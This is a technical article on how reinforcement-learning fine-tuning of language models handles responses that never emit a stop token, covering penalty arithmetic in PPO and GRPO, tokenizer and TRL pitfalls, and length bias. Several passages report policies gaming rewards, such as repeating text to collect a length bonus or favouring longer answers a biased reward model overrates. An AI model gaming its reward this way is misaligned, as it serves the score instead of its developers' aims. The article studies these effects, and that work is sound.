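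Software often rescales rewards or advantages before the update, so the value used to change the weights differs from the one in the settings. Huang and colleagues' code can optionally divide the rewards by their standard deviation, and it always rescales the advantages to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Ivison and colleagues rescale only the advantages. The −12 in the example would shrink or grow depending on what else was in the batch.

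### The penalty in GRPO

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the penalty for a truncated response applies equally to all its tokens, including those in any part that was correct.

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for TRL's version of the algorithm, starts with an example that rewards only answer accuracy. The example has no specific penalty for a missing stop token, so a truncated response usually gets the same reward as a wrong answer. TRL logs the share of truncated responses in each batch. Instead of penalising these responses, users can exclude them from the update with the `mask_truncated_completions` setting, which has a different effect on what the policy learns.

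A trainer who wants a non-stop penalty can write a second reward function that returns −1 for a response without a stop token and 0 otherwise. TRL adds up the rewards from all functions, so the penalty works by subtraction. Take a group of four responses in which one is correct, two are wrong, and one is truncated:

| Response | Accuracy reward | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
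|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncated | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −1.41 |

The penalty more than doubles the pressure against the truncated response. It also removes the pressure against the two wrong answers, because their rewards are now average for the group. As a result, the policy learns less from this prompt about accuracy and more about finishing its responses.

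Ai2 has also moved from PPO to GRPO. According to Ai2's *Welcome to Open Instruct*, it released Tülu 3.1 in February 2025, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with its GRPO recipe, which outperformed the Tülu 3 model of the same size on almost all of its tests. Olmo 3 followed in November 2025. The −10 penalty in Ai2's PPO documentation applies to the Tülu 3 recipe, and the two newer models may not have used it.

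Other software has kept a penalty after moving away from PPO. NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of ProRLv2 in NeMo RL* describes a training recipe that includes a "stop properly" penalty for responses that reach the maximum length without a stop token. Like GRPO, the recipe has no critic. It subtracts the average reward for a prompt's responses from each response's reward, then rescales the results across the batch.

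When a group average is subtracted from the rewards, the penalty can't discourage truncation if every response to a difficult prompt is truncated, because they all receive the same penalty and the average removes it. If the penalty replaces the score, all four rewards in a group might be −1, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If the penalty is subtracted from the score, reward model scores of 3, 0, −2 and −5 become 2, −1, −3 and −6. Their average falls from −1 to −2, so the advantages are the same as they would have been without a penalty. The policy then learns to prefer some unfinished responses over others, using scores that the reward model never learned to give. In PPO, the same four responses would still be penalised, because the critic's prediction doesn't depend on how the other responses to that prompt turned out.

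## When the stop token is never learned or goes undetected

A non-stop penalty only works if the policy sometimes produces the stop token and the training software detects it. Mistakes in the training data can leave a model that almost never stops, and if the software misses the stop token, it can penalise answers that ended properly. These problems may not cause an error message, so a run can continue for days with the wrong rewards.

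### Padding with the stop token

Before reinforcement learning, trainers usually teach a model to imitate example answers, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* documentation gives the loss as

loss = −Σ log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where y_t is the token at position t. The model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, and it learns to stop in the same way, by predicting the stop token at the end of each example. Examples differ in length, so the software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens and leaves the padding out of the loss.

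Stop-token handling goes wrong if the padding token and the stop token are the same. GPT-2 has no padding token because its pretraining joined texts together, separated by stop tokens, and cut the result into chunks of equal length. Huang and colleagues' earlier study of OpenAI's 2019 code describes the common workaround of using the stop token as padding.

Suppose an example answer is "It is Canberra." With its stop token it has five tokens, and the software pads it to seven.

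| Position | Token | In the loss with a separate padding token? | In the loss with the stop token as padding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "It" | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | "is" | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | "Canberra" | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | "." | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Stop token | Yes | No |
| 6 | Padding | No | No |
| 7 | Padding | No | No |

In the last column, positions 5 to 7 all hold the same token, so a program that masks padding by token ID masks all three. As a result, the model learns to write the full stop but not to end the answer after it.

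For this reason, Huang and colleagues advise against the workaround, and say that models trained with it often don't stop writing. They used a separate padding token, and their final models always learned to end their summaries.

A model's failure to learn the stop token doesn't show up in the training loss. In the forum thread *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation*, a user trained a small version of GPT-2 on texts separated by stop tokens. The loss fell steadily, but the model always wrote until it reached the length limit. A later post attributed the problem to the batch preparation program, which always masks the padding token.

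The workaround doesn't always have this effect. In *PAD token set to EOS*, PereLluis13 asked why a published chat model still ended its turns even though its training recipe used the stop token as padding. The model may have already learned the token during pretraining, where it separates texts.

The simplest fix is a padding token that has no other use. Meta provides one for Llama 3.1, and OpenAI's 2019 code used a number outside GPT-2's vocabulary. Software can also mask padding by position instead of by token number, as the GRPO trainer in Hugging Face's TRL library (*grpo_trainer.py*) does. If the tokenizer has no padding token, the trainer still pads with the stop token, but it records the length of each response, so the real stop token stays in the update. For supervised fine-tuning, an older version of the *TRL documentation* warns users to keep the padding and stop tokens different.

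A model can also fail to learn the stop token because the training examples don't contain one. In *Learning to generate EOS tokens*, vwxyzjn reported that TRL's supervised trainer sometimes didn't add a stop token to examples, and proposed a template that adds one to each. Printing a single processed example reveals whether the stop token is missing from the end of the answer or excluded from the loss.

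Reinforcement learning is a poor way to repair a model that never learned the stop token, because it can reinforce the token only in responses that contain it. Correcting the supervised training examples and repeating that stage is better.

### Chat templates with their own end-of-turn token

A chat template converts a conversation into a single text with markers showing who is speaking and where each turn ends. The token that ends a turn may differ from the tokenizer's end-of-sequence (EOS) token. For Llama 3, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes an end-of-turn token, which closes a message, and an end-of-text token, which is equivalent to EOS. Meta adds that in Llama 3.1, only the base models, which have had no chat training, generate the end-of-text token. A program that checks only for that token would count nearly every answer from the chat version as truncated.

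According to Forgather's *EOS Tokens and generate() Stopping Criteria*, Hugging Face's standard generation function checks each new token's ID against a list and stops if it finds a match. For the chat version of Llama 3, the list contains 128001 (end of text), 128008 (end of message) and 128009 (end of turn). Three files in a model's folder can contain stop tokens, and they may list different ones.

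| File | How the generation function uses it |
|---|---|
| `tokenizer_config.json` | Not at all |
| `config.json` | Only if the third file is missing |
| `generation_config.json` | As the list of tokens to stop on |

According to Forgather, the most common mistake occurs when someone adds a chat format to a base model by hand. The tokenizer then has the new end-of-turn token, but `generation_config.json` still lists only the old stop token. The model ends its turn correctly, but generation continues until the length limit. Listing both tokens in that file fixes the problem without retraining, because the setting only affects when generation stops.

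TRL's GRPO trainer takes one stop token from the tokenizer and uses it to end generation, cut the response and test for truncation. The test counts a response as truncated unless its last token is the stop token or the padding token. Users can add more stop tokens to the generation settings, but the test doesn't check for them.

Suppose the tokenizer lists end-of-text as its stop token, padding has its own token, and a user adds the end-of-turn token to the generation settings. Answers then stop where they should, and Hugging Face's generator pads the shorter ones in a batch to the length of the longest. The padded answers pass the trainer's truncation test because they end in padding, but the trainer treats that padding as part of what the policy wrote. The longest answer has no padding and ends in the end-of-turn token, so the trainer counts it as truncated even if it is far below the length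 limit.

### Software that removes the stop token

Software often deletes special tokens before it returns the text, because users don't want to see them. For example, the program in Pharia Skill's *Source code for pharia_skill.llama3.response* deletes Llama 3's end-of-turn and end-of-message tokens, then any spaces around the answer. The remaining text doesn't show whether the model finished the answer or was cut off.

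TRL's GRPO trainer also removes special tokens from the text it passes to reward functions, so a non-stop penalty that searches this text for the stop token will penalise every response. The penalty should instead check the token IDs, which TRL passes to the same function as `completion_ids`.

Some programs stop generating when the end of the response matches a phrase the user has chosen, so the response has no stop token. Many inference engines, the programs that run a model to generate text, also return the reason generation ended, such as a stop condition or the length limit. A trainer can use that reason when the stop token is missing or ambiguous.

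Removing the tokens can also change the reward model's score. If the prompts are plain text, TRL joins each prompt to the cleaned response, so the reward model never receives the stop token. Its score then comes from the last word or punctuation mark. For the Reddit summary discussed earlier, this would have lowered the score from 0.65 to 0.24.

If the prompts are conversations, TRL formats the cleaned response with the reward model's chat template. The Llama 3.1 template in the forum thread *Why does tokenizer.apply_chat_template() add multiple eos tokens?* adds an end-of-turn token after every message. With this template, a truncated response would reach the reward model as if it had ended normally. The trainer has to check the original tokens for truncation before applying the template.

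### Sampling past the stop token

OpenAI's 2019 code generated a fixed number of tokens and kept sampling after a stop token. If a 24-token response reaches its stop token at position 5, the policy produced the remaining 19 tokens after it had finished. A program that doesn't remove these tokens would score them too. If it checks only the last token, it would also mark the response as truncated.

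The two studies by Huang and colleagues differ on whether OpenAI's later summarisation code did the same. The first says the code stopped at the stop token, and the second says it kept sampling and cut the text afterwards. Both methods would produce the same summaries as long as the cut works.

To reproduce the old behaviour of sampling past the stop token in Hugging Face's generator, Huang and colleagues had to delete the token from the model's own generation settings, because those settings overrode an empty value in a new configuration. If someone saves a model with the token deleted and later trains it with ordinary software, its answers may run to the length limit.

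Software that cuts the text correctly must still exclude the leftover positions from its calculations. *Fix Attention Mask in GRPO* (andyl98, 2025) changed TRL's code so that the model would also ignore tokens after the first stop token when calculating probabilities. A concern in the discussion was that these tokens had entered the KL penalty, but a TRL maintainer pointed out that the loss already excluded them.

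### Agents that end many turns

A tool-using agent may end a turn before finishing its task. For example, it may request a calculation, then continue after an outside program runs the calculator and appends the result. Llama 3.1 uses its end-of-message token for such pauses. Other models may use one token to end both tool requests and final answers.

The usual procedure for chat models fails when an agent uses tools, because the agent emits a stop token with its first tool request. A test for any stop token in the response passes at that point, and deleting everything after the first stop token would remove most of the agent's work. TRL instead tests the last token of the whole sequence.

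That test can still miss unfinished responses when TRL users limit the number of rounds of tool calls. If the agent requests another tool after the final round, the tool doesn't run and the sequence ends with the request. The last token is a stop token, so TRL counts the response as finished although the agent never gave an answer. Anyone who sets such a limit also needs to check that the last turn isn't a tool request.

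Converting tokens to text and back causes other errors. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes a common design in which the program converts each turn to text to look for tool requests, then converts the whole conversation back into tokens at the end. Different token sequences can produce the same text, so the new tokens may differ from the ones the policy sampled, in which case the update trains on tokens the policy never chose.

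One of the article's examples shows how this could also break a test for truncation. A Qwen2.5 model answers "4." with the tokens 19, 13 and 151645, the last of which ends the turn. The model's chat template adds a line break, so the templated answer becomes 19, 13, 151645 and 198. A program that checks whether the last token is 151645 would then mark every finished answer as truncated.

The article solves this by storing the sampled tokens and never converting them back from text. A truncated response then ends without its closing token. The alternative is to use a separate conversion program, called a renderer, for each family of models. A renderer has to add a closing token to a turn that the limit cut off, and leave that token out of the loss. Any test for truncation must therefore happen before the renderer adds the closing token.

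### What false truncation does to training

In this example, all four responses in a GRPO group ended properly. Two are correct and get a reward of 1, and two are wrong and get 0. The trainer replaces the reward of any truncated response with −1. In the last column of the table, the software recognises only the end-of-text token.

| Response | Advantage if detection works | Advantage if all count as truncated | Advantage if two count as truncated |
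|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, ends with end-of-turn token | 1 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Correct, ends with end-of-text token | 1 | 0 | 1.51 |
| Wrong, ends with end-of-text token | −1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Wrong, ends with end-of-turn token | −1 | 0 | −0.90 |

If all four responses count as truncated, they all earn −1 and the policy learns nothing from the rewards, just as it would if the limit had really cut them all off. Leaving truncated responses out of the update has the same result, since no responses remain. Subtracting a penalty does no harm here, because it leaves the advantages unchanged.

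Partial detection is worse. The first response is correct and ends as the chat template requires, but its advantage is −0.90. That advantage also applies to the end-of-turn token, so the update makes the policy less likely to stop correctly. The third response is wrong but has a positive advantage. With enough such groups, the policy may stop less often or switch to the end-of-text token, which some chat software doesn't stop on.

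If every response received a score of −1, the critic in PPO would gradually learn to predict −1, and the advantages from the score would shrink towards zero. The policy would then change mainly because of the KL penalty.

### Checking a training run

GRPO's reported loss is little help in finding these faults, because it can be close to zero in a healthy run. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a reply shows that one user's final loss of about 0.000022 was almost exactly the KL penalty. The reply also cites the non-zero gradients as proof that the model was learning, but they show only that the weights were changing, since the KL penalty could produce gradients even if every advantage were zero. TRL's `frac_reward_zero_std` is more informative. Under the default settings, it gives the share of responses that belong to groups where every response earned the same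 reward. A value near 1 means that the rewards provide almost nothing to learn from, but prompts that are far too easy or too hard can also cause this in an ordinary run.

The number of stop tokens is a better place to start. Hugging Face logs it in TRL's PPO trainer as `val/num_eos_tokens`, and Ai2 logs it in Open Instruct as `val/num_stop_token_ids`. For ordinary chat, this count should be close to the number of responses and never higher. The count and the response lengths together narrow down the fault.

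| Stop tokens counted | Response lengths | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Nearly all at the limit | The model never learned the token, or generation doesn't stop on it |
| Almost none | Mostly below the limit | The software removed the token or is looking for a different one |
| Several per response | Any | The count includes padding or text after the first stop token |
| About one per response, but a high truncation rate | Mostly below the limit | The test for truncation looks in the wrong place |

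TRL's GRPO trainer logs the truncation rate as `completions/clipped_ratio`, along with the mean length of all responses and of finished ones. These numbers allow a simple check. If every truncated response has reached the limit, then

mean length = c × L + (1 − c) × m

where c is the truncation rate, L the limit and m the mean length of finished responses. With a limit of 256, a truncation rate of 75 percent and finished responses of 100 tokens on average, the mean length should be 217. If the log shows 120, the supposedly truncated responses average only 127 tokens, so most of them can't have reached the limit. The check doesn't work for agents, because TRL leaves tool results out of the lengths it logs but counts them towards the limit.

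Finally, anyone training a model should look at how individual responses end. The sample log in TRL's PPO documentation shows the stop token and the padding after it. The GRPO trainer removes special tokens from its logged samples, so a finished answer looks the same as one cut off by the length limit at the end of a sentence. Printing the last few token IDs shows the difference. If a response that reached the limit contains an end-of-turn token partway through, generation failed to stop there. If it contains no such token and repeats itself, the policy is probably stuck in a loop, which is a training problem rather than a detection fault.

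Stop-token handling is easiest to check before training starts. A trainer can ask the model a few dozen easy questions with a generous token limit and print the last token of each answer. Nearly all of these should be tokens the training software recognises as a stop.

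## How large the penalty should be, and what it teaches

A reward of −1 for truncated responses can be a severe penalty or no penalty at all, depending on what finished responses earn. For a single prompt, let p be the probability that the policy finishes within the budget, m the average reward of its finished responses, and t the average reward of its truncated ones. The expected reward is

E[R] = p·m + (1 − p)·t

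If p rises while m and t stay the same, the expected reward changes at the rate

dE[R]/dp = m − t

Training therefore pushes the policy towards finishing only if t is below m, and it pushes harder when the gap is larger. The sign of t doesn't matter. A reward of 5 for truncated responses discourages truncation if finished responses average 7, and a reward of −1 encourages it if finished responses average −3.

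The gap also changes during training. It started at about 1 for Ziegler and colleagues, whose original model averaged 0. If training raised the average to 2, the same penalty would leave a gap of 3. On the 22-year-old's Reddit post, the gap changes sign. The finished summaries scored below −1 before reinforcement learning, but the one that Huang and colleagues print from a PPO-trained model scored 2.87, 3.9 points above the fixed score. A trainer who checks only that t is below the average finished score can therefore miss prompts on which unfinished responses score higher than finished ones.

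### When truncated responses earn zero

When trainers score responses with automatic checks, they often add no special penalty for truncation. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for a response that is correct and no longer than a set number of tokens, and 0 for anything else. Truncated responses get t = 0, so the gap m − t equals m, the share of finished responses that are correct. Finishing raises the expected reward by 0.8 on a prompt where 80 percent of finished answers are correct, by 0.05 where 5 percent are correct, and by nothing on a prompt the policy never solves. The incentive to finish is therefore weakest on hard prompts, which tend to produce the longest responses.

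A reward of zero can still be low enough to discourage overlong responses. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with zero reward for responses over the length limit. Average length fell by more than 70 percent with no loss of accuracy, although they had to change other parts of the training algorithm to achieve this. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* describes a training run in which the policy first learned to finish more often, and the accuracy of its finished responses started to improve only after about 100 steps.

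A trainer can also set t to zero without intending to. Ye, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I*, define the reward at token t as

r_t = R(q, o) · 1(o_t = EOS) − β · log-ratio_t

where q is the prompt, o the response, and 1(o_t = EOS) equals 1 at the stop token and 0 elsewhere. A truncated response has no stop token, so under this formula it never receives R and earns 0 apart from the KL penalty.

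That zero interacts badly with one of their reward functions, which adds a bonus for long reasoning in the form of a smaller deduction:

R = 0.8 · (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.2 · 1,000 / length

The table applies both formulas as written, before any rescaling and without the KL penalty.

| Length when finished | Correct | Wrong | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 tokens | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |
| 500 tokens | 0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
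| 2,000 tokens | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 4,000 tokens | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0 |

A finished wrong answer always earns less than a truncated one. Finishing at 500 tokens earns more on average than being truncated only if the policy is right more than half the time, and at 2,000 tokens only if it is right more than 12.5 percent of the time. On problems where its accuracy is lower, the policy does better by writing until the limit. Ye and colleagues report that models often exploited the length bonus by repeating themselves, but they don't say how many of those responses were truncated. Their other version replaces the bonus with a language model's rating of effort between 0 and 1. Finished answers then earn at least 0, which removes the incentive to write until the limit.

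The KL penalty gives some protection against truncated responses, because its average value at each token is never negative and truncated responses have the most tokens. With β = 0.05 and an average log-ratio of 0.005 per token, the penalty is about 1.0 for a response that fills a budget of 4,096 tokens and about 0.13 for a 500-token response. Trainers who switch off the KL penalty lose this protection.

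### A group of eight

GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so a larger gap between rewards does not simply produce a larger update. For example, a group of eight responses to a mathematics problem might contain four correct answers that earn 1, two finished but wrong answers that earn 0, and two truncated responses.

| Reward for truncated responses | Advantage, correct | Advantage, wrong | Advantage, truncated | Difference between correct and wrong |
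|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |
| −1 | 0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 | 1.21 |
| −2 | 0.82 | 0 | −1.63 | 0.82 |
| −10 | 0.65 | 0.43 | −1.73 | 0.22 |

With a penalty of 2, the reward for a wrong answer equals the group average. With any larger penalty, wrong answers have a positive advantage because they ended with a stop token, so the update makes the policy more likely to repeat them.

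Changing the penalty from −1 to −10 increases the pressure against truncated responses by only 14 percent, from −1.51 to −1.73, and no penalty can take it past −1.73 in this group. The change also shrinks the difference between correct and wrong answers by more than four-fifths. The policy still gets a stronger push towards correct answers than wrong ones, so it can keep learning to answer correctly, but much more slowly.

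The threshold of 2 is specific to this group. In general, a penalty of size P gives wrong answers a positive advantage if

P > number of correct responses / number of truncated responses

Early in training, when truncation is common, this ceiling can be low. The ceiling is 0.75 if 40 percent of a group's responses are truncated and 30 percent are correct, so even a penalty of 1 is too large. It rises to 25 if 2 percent are truncated and 50 percent are correct. A penalty that rewards wrong answers in the first hundred steps may therefore be harmless later.

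Giving a positive advantage to wrong answers that finish may be useful for a while, because a policy that rarely finishes can't earn rewards for correct answers. But the advantage applies to the whole response, including the faulty reasoning, and a smaller penalty would also teach the policy to finish.

### When the size cancels out

In some groups the size of the penalty makes no difference. Suppose six of the eight responses are wrong and two are truncated. Without a penalty, all eight earn 0 and the policy learns nothing. With a penalty of 10, the wrong answers have an advantage of 0.58 and the truncated ones −1.73. A penalty of 0.01 gives the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the penalty. A trainer who chooses a tiny penalty to be cautious therefore gets the same effect as a large one on prompts that the policy can't solve.

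*Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) works out the same effect for a penalty that grows with length. When every response to a prompt is correct, the rewards lie between 1 − α and 1, where α is the size of the penalty. If they are spread evenly over that range, the mean is 1 − α/2 and the standard deviation is α/√12. The shortest response then has an advantage of

(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3 ≈ 1.73

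whatever the value of α. When the researchers trained with this rescaling, response length and accuracy both fell sharply, so their method leaves it out. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports that GRPO magnified its length penalty in the same way and made the model attend to length at the expense of accuracy. It abandoned GRPO for that reason.

One remedy is to subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Liu and colleagues adopted it after finding that tighter limits increase the spread of advantages. The average variance per prompt rose from 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens to 0.40 with a limit of 4,000. Under GRPO, accuracy on a mathematics competition fell throughout training. With batch-wide rescaling, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended roughly 3 percent higher at a similar response length.

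Their truncated responses earned 0, however, and batch-wide rescaling is less forgiving of a large negative reward. Suppose one group in ten looks like the group of eight above, and the other nine each contain four correct and four wrong answers. Only 2.5 percent of all responses are truncated. In the nine groups without truncation, the advantages are

| Reward for truncated responses | Correct | Wrong |
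|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| −1 | 0.92 | −0.92 |
| −10 | 0.32 | −0.32 |

A few outliers at −10 reduce the accuracy signal by two-thirds on prompts where every response finished. PPO code that rescales advantages across a batch, as Huang and colleagues' code does, can have the same problem.

### Experiments on the size of penalties

Experiments that vary only the size of a fixed non-stop penalty are hard to find, so the case against large penalties rests mainly on arithmetic like this. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of penalties.

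*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* multiplies its length penalty by a coefficient and tests seven values for each of two models, from 1 to 30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 1 to 10 for one with 7 billion. Responses generally became shorter as the coefficient rose. The best results came near the bottom of each range, at 2 for the smaller model and 4 for the larger one. These values don't carry over to a non-stop penalty, because the length penalty also affects responses that finish.

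*ATLAS* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, compares training with and without a length penalty but doesn't vary the penalty's size. Without the penalty, sequences were 43.8 percent longer on average and accuracy was no better.

A direct test would train the same policy several times, with a different reward for truncated responses each time, such as 0, −0.25, −1 and −10. It would have to report the accuracy of finished responses separately, since overall accuracy can rise just because fewer responses are truncated. It should also use both forms of rescaling, because under GRPO the runs may differ less than the penalties do.

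### Which tokens take the blame

In PPO, the penalty mostly affects the last few dozen tokens until the critic learns to predict truncation, and a larger penalty does not reach much further back. With λ = 0.95, if the critic predicts a reward of 2 and the response receives −1, the advantage is below −0.1 for the last 66 tokens. If the response receives −10, this increases only to the last 93 tokens, while the last token's advantage becomes four times as negative.

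Only a more accurate critic can move the blame further back, and a large penalty makes the critic's job harder. At each token, an accurate critic would predict

V = (1 − q)·m + q·t

where q is the probability that the response will be truncated. Suppose finished responses average 0.6 and the critic misjudges q by five percentage points. With t = −1, its prediction is off by 0.08. With t = −10, it is off by 0.53, more than half the difference between a correct and a wrong answer. That error goes straight into the advantages of responses that finish.

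Outliers also dominate the critic's training, because its loss is the square of the prediction error. If the critic predicts 0.6, a finished wrong answer contributes 0.36 to the loss and an unexpected truncation at −10 contributes 112, about 300 times as much. Some implementations limit this effect. Ye and colleagues clip rewards to between −10 and 10. Huang and colleagues clip the critic's updates, so that a prediction receives no further gradient from the loss once it has moved by 0.2 within a batch. At that rate, a prediction needs about eight batches to fall from 0.6 to −1, and 53 to fall to −10.

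GRPO penalizes every token in a truncated response equally, so whether training reinforces or discourages a good step depends on which other responses contain it. Suppose that in the group of eight, the four correct responses and the two truncated ones begin with the right method, while the two wrong ones begin with a mistaken one. Ignoring any weighting by length, the net effect on the right method's opening tokens is the sum of the advantages of the six responses that share them.

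| Reward for truncated responses | Net push on the right method |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 |
| −1 | 0.6 |
| −10 | −0.9 |

With a −10 penalty, the update makes the right method less likely, even though every correct answer used it. This happens once the penalty exceeds 2, which is also when wrong answers start to get a positive advantage. The two thresholds are the same because the advantages in a group add up to zero.

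### Is the limit part of the task?

All of these calculations treat truncation as a failure, but whether it is one depends on why the limit exists. Researchers studied this question in robots and games before it arose for chat models. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes tasks where the agent really does have a fixed amount of time from tasks where the limit only makes training more convenient and the agent should learn to behave well indefinitely.

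Their simplest illustration is a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, and an episode ends after three steps. They trained three agents:

| Agent | What it learned |
|---|---|
| Knows how many steps remain | Goes to the nearest goal if there is time, and otherwise stays put |
| Treats the limit as an interruption | Heads for the 50, however far away it is |
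| Ordinary agent | Heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't get there in time |

The first agent's behaviour is best if the three-step limit is real, and the second agent's is best if it is not. The ordinary agent's behaviour suits neither case, because it treats the end of the episode as final but has no information about when it will come.

If a chat model's token budget is part of the task, for instance because the deployed product will impose the same limit, a truncated answer is a real failure and should score below a finished one. The policy should then have access to the number of tokens remaining. Pardo and colleagues point out that with a fixed limit, the elapsed time is enough. A language model can in principle infer this from the text it has already written, though it may not count accurately. If it can't, it may learn to write less in general without learning to wrap up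 when the budget is nearly gone.

Giving a model its remaining time can also change how it behaves near the limit. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to move as far as possible in 300 steps, with the remaining time as an input. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end, and would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. A chat model trained with a strict length limit could similarly learn to make a hasty guess near the limit, and keep doing so after its developers raise it.

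If the budget exists only to save memory and time, a truncated response is an interrupted one. Pardo and colleagues' remedy is to let the critic estimate the missing remainder, which they call partial-episode bootstrapping. The critic's training target becomes

target = r, if the task itself ended
target = r + γ·V(next state), otherwise, including when time ran out

where γ is the discount factor. The one-legged robot trained this way in episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps. For a chat model, the rule would replace the fixed reward t with V, the critic's forecast at the last token. If the critic predicts 2 throughout a response that hits the limit, the surprise at the last token is 0, where a penalty of −10 would have made it −12. The interruption neither rewards nor punishes the policy.

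The remedy is harder to apply to text because the critic has to predict what would happen after the limit, and no response in training goes past it. Pardo and colleagues warn that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions and suggest starting episodes from varied states. A trainer could imitate this by starting some responses from partly written answers, but chat training normally starts every response at its first token.

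Endless text is a more serious difficulty. Ye and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both set γ to 1. If the policy repeats one sentence forever, it receives no reward apart from the KL penalty, and the bootstrapping rule only requires the value at each token to equal the value at the next. Any constant satisfies that rule, so a critic that starts with a high forecast for the loop may never lower it. Pardo and colleagues used a γ of 0.99 in their robot experiments, which would make the value of a loop decay to zero. In a chat model, it would also reduce a reward of 1 that arrives 1,000 tokens later to 0.00004. A non-stop penalty is cruder, but it lowers the value of a loop. GRPO can't use bootstrapping because it has no critic to supply the forecast.

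### Stopping too early

A policy can avoid a non-stop penalty by finishing its work faster or by giving up. Suppose a policy partway through a hard problem can stop now with a guess and earn 0. If it continues, it runs out of tokens with probability q, and otherwise it gets the right answer half the time. The expected reward for continuing is 0.5·(1 − q) + q·t, where t is the reward for running out of tokens, so giving up has the higher expected reward when q exceeds 0.5 / (0.5 − t).

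| Reward for truncated responses | Giving up pays if the risk of truncation exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | Never |
| −0.25 | 67% |
| −1 | 33% |
| −10 | 5% |

If a truncated response earns −10, the policy should abandon a problem it has a 50 percent chance of solving once the risk of truncation passes 5 percent. Tülu 3 also used −10, but it gave correct answers a reward of 10, so its penalty corresponds to the row for −1.

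Policies can also become too brief when truncated responses receive a reward of 0. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs with a limit of 4,000 tokens, the average length settled at about 2,000. They attribute this to the mix of prompts. Early in training, all 16 responses received 0 for nearly half of the prompts, mostly because of truncation. Later, all 16 were correct for nearly 40 percent of prompts, and they argue that the model overfitted to these easy prompts and their short answers. That explanation is incomplete, because advantages are zero when every response in a group receives the same reward. The harm is more likely indirect, since only a small and unrepresentative set of prompts remains to learn from. Liu and colleagues discarded both kinds of prompt and sampled new ones until the batch was full, which would address either problem. Response length then fell quickly before growing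 back towards the limit.

Pushing directly on the stop token can cost accuracy too. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) takes responses that an automatic judge has accepted, cuts each one right after its final answer, and checks that the judge still accepts it. It then adds a loss term equal to

1 − p(EOS | prompt, shortened response)

averaged over these responses. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way wrote 2,979 fewer tokens per response than the paper's baseline but was 4.65 percentage points less accurate. Training on concise rewrites of verified answers gave better accuracy. The loss rewards stopping only after a correct answer, so the drop is surprising. One possible reason is that the raised probability of stopping spreads to earlier points, where the model would otherwise have checked its work or tried another approach. This was a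 loss term and not a reward, so it shows what pressure to stop can do but not how a particular non-stop penalty would behave.

Researchers have also penalised stop tokens for coming too soon. Ding and Soricut (2017), in *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient*, trained models to write headlines and image captions. Their method built each training sequence one word at a time, partly according to how much each word would raise the overlap with a human-written reference. This favoured short outputs. After "a street", for example, the stop token could offer the largest immediate gain, although five words of the reference were still unused. They therefore added

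EOS_t = −1 if the token at position t is the stop token and t < reference length, otherwise 0

The overlap score can't exceed 1, so the reward for a single word could never be larger than the penalty for stopping early. A rule like this works for captions because each one has a reference of known length. An open-ended chat prompt has no reference length, and a non-stop penalty alone doesn't reward the policy for writing anything before the stop token.

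## Length bias: what a non-stop penalty prevents and what it leaves untouched

A non-stop penalty depends on whether a response contains a stop token, not on how many tokens came before it. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, a 40-token answer avoids the penalty, and so does a 1,000-token answer that repeats the same 40 tokens. Responses can therefore grow throughout training even if almost none of them are truncated.

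Length bias is the tendency of a reward or training method to favour longer responses regardless of quality. It can come from a reward model that scores long answers higher, from rewards given for each token, or from the way GRPO averages the loss over a response's tokens.

### Reward models that prefer long answers

People who compare two answers often prefer the longer one, sometimes because it contains more useful information. A reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward length itself.

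In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues studied length bias in three settings, including web questions and technical questions. They compared the scores of responses of similar length before and after PPO. Most of the improvement in score came from the policy writing longer responses, not better responses of the same length. Training with a reward that depended only on length reproduced most of the improvement over the imitation-trained starting model. The researchers traced the bias mainly to the reward models, which had learned it from the preference data.

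*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tried to remove length bias from the reward model. It trains two reward heads on the same network, one to correlate with length and the other not to, and discards the length head before reinforcement learning. This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length.

Rewards based on written criteria can have the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. A response could earn 0.9 for the right answer, 0.1 for the right format and up to 0.5 for reasoning that met a list of yes-or-no criteria. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the criteria and judged the responses. The full method also penalizes length. Without this penalty, responses kept getting longer and their length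 became unstable.

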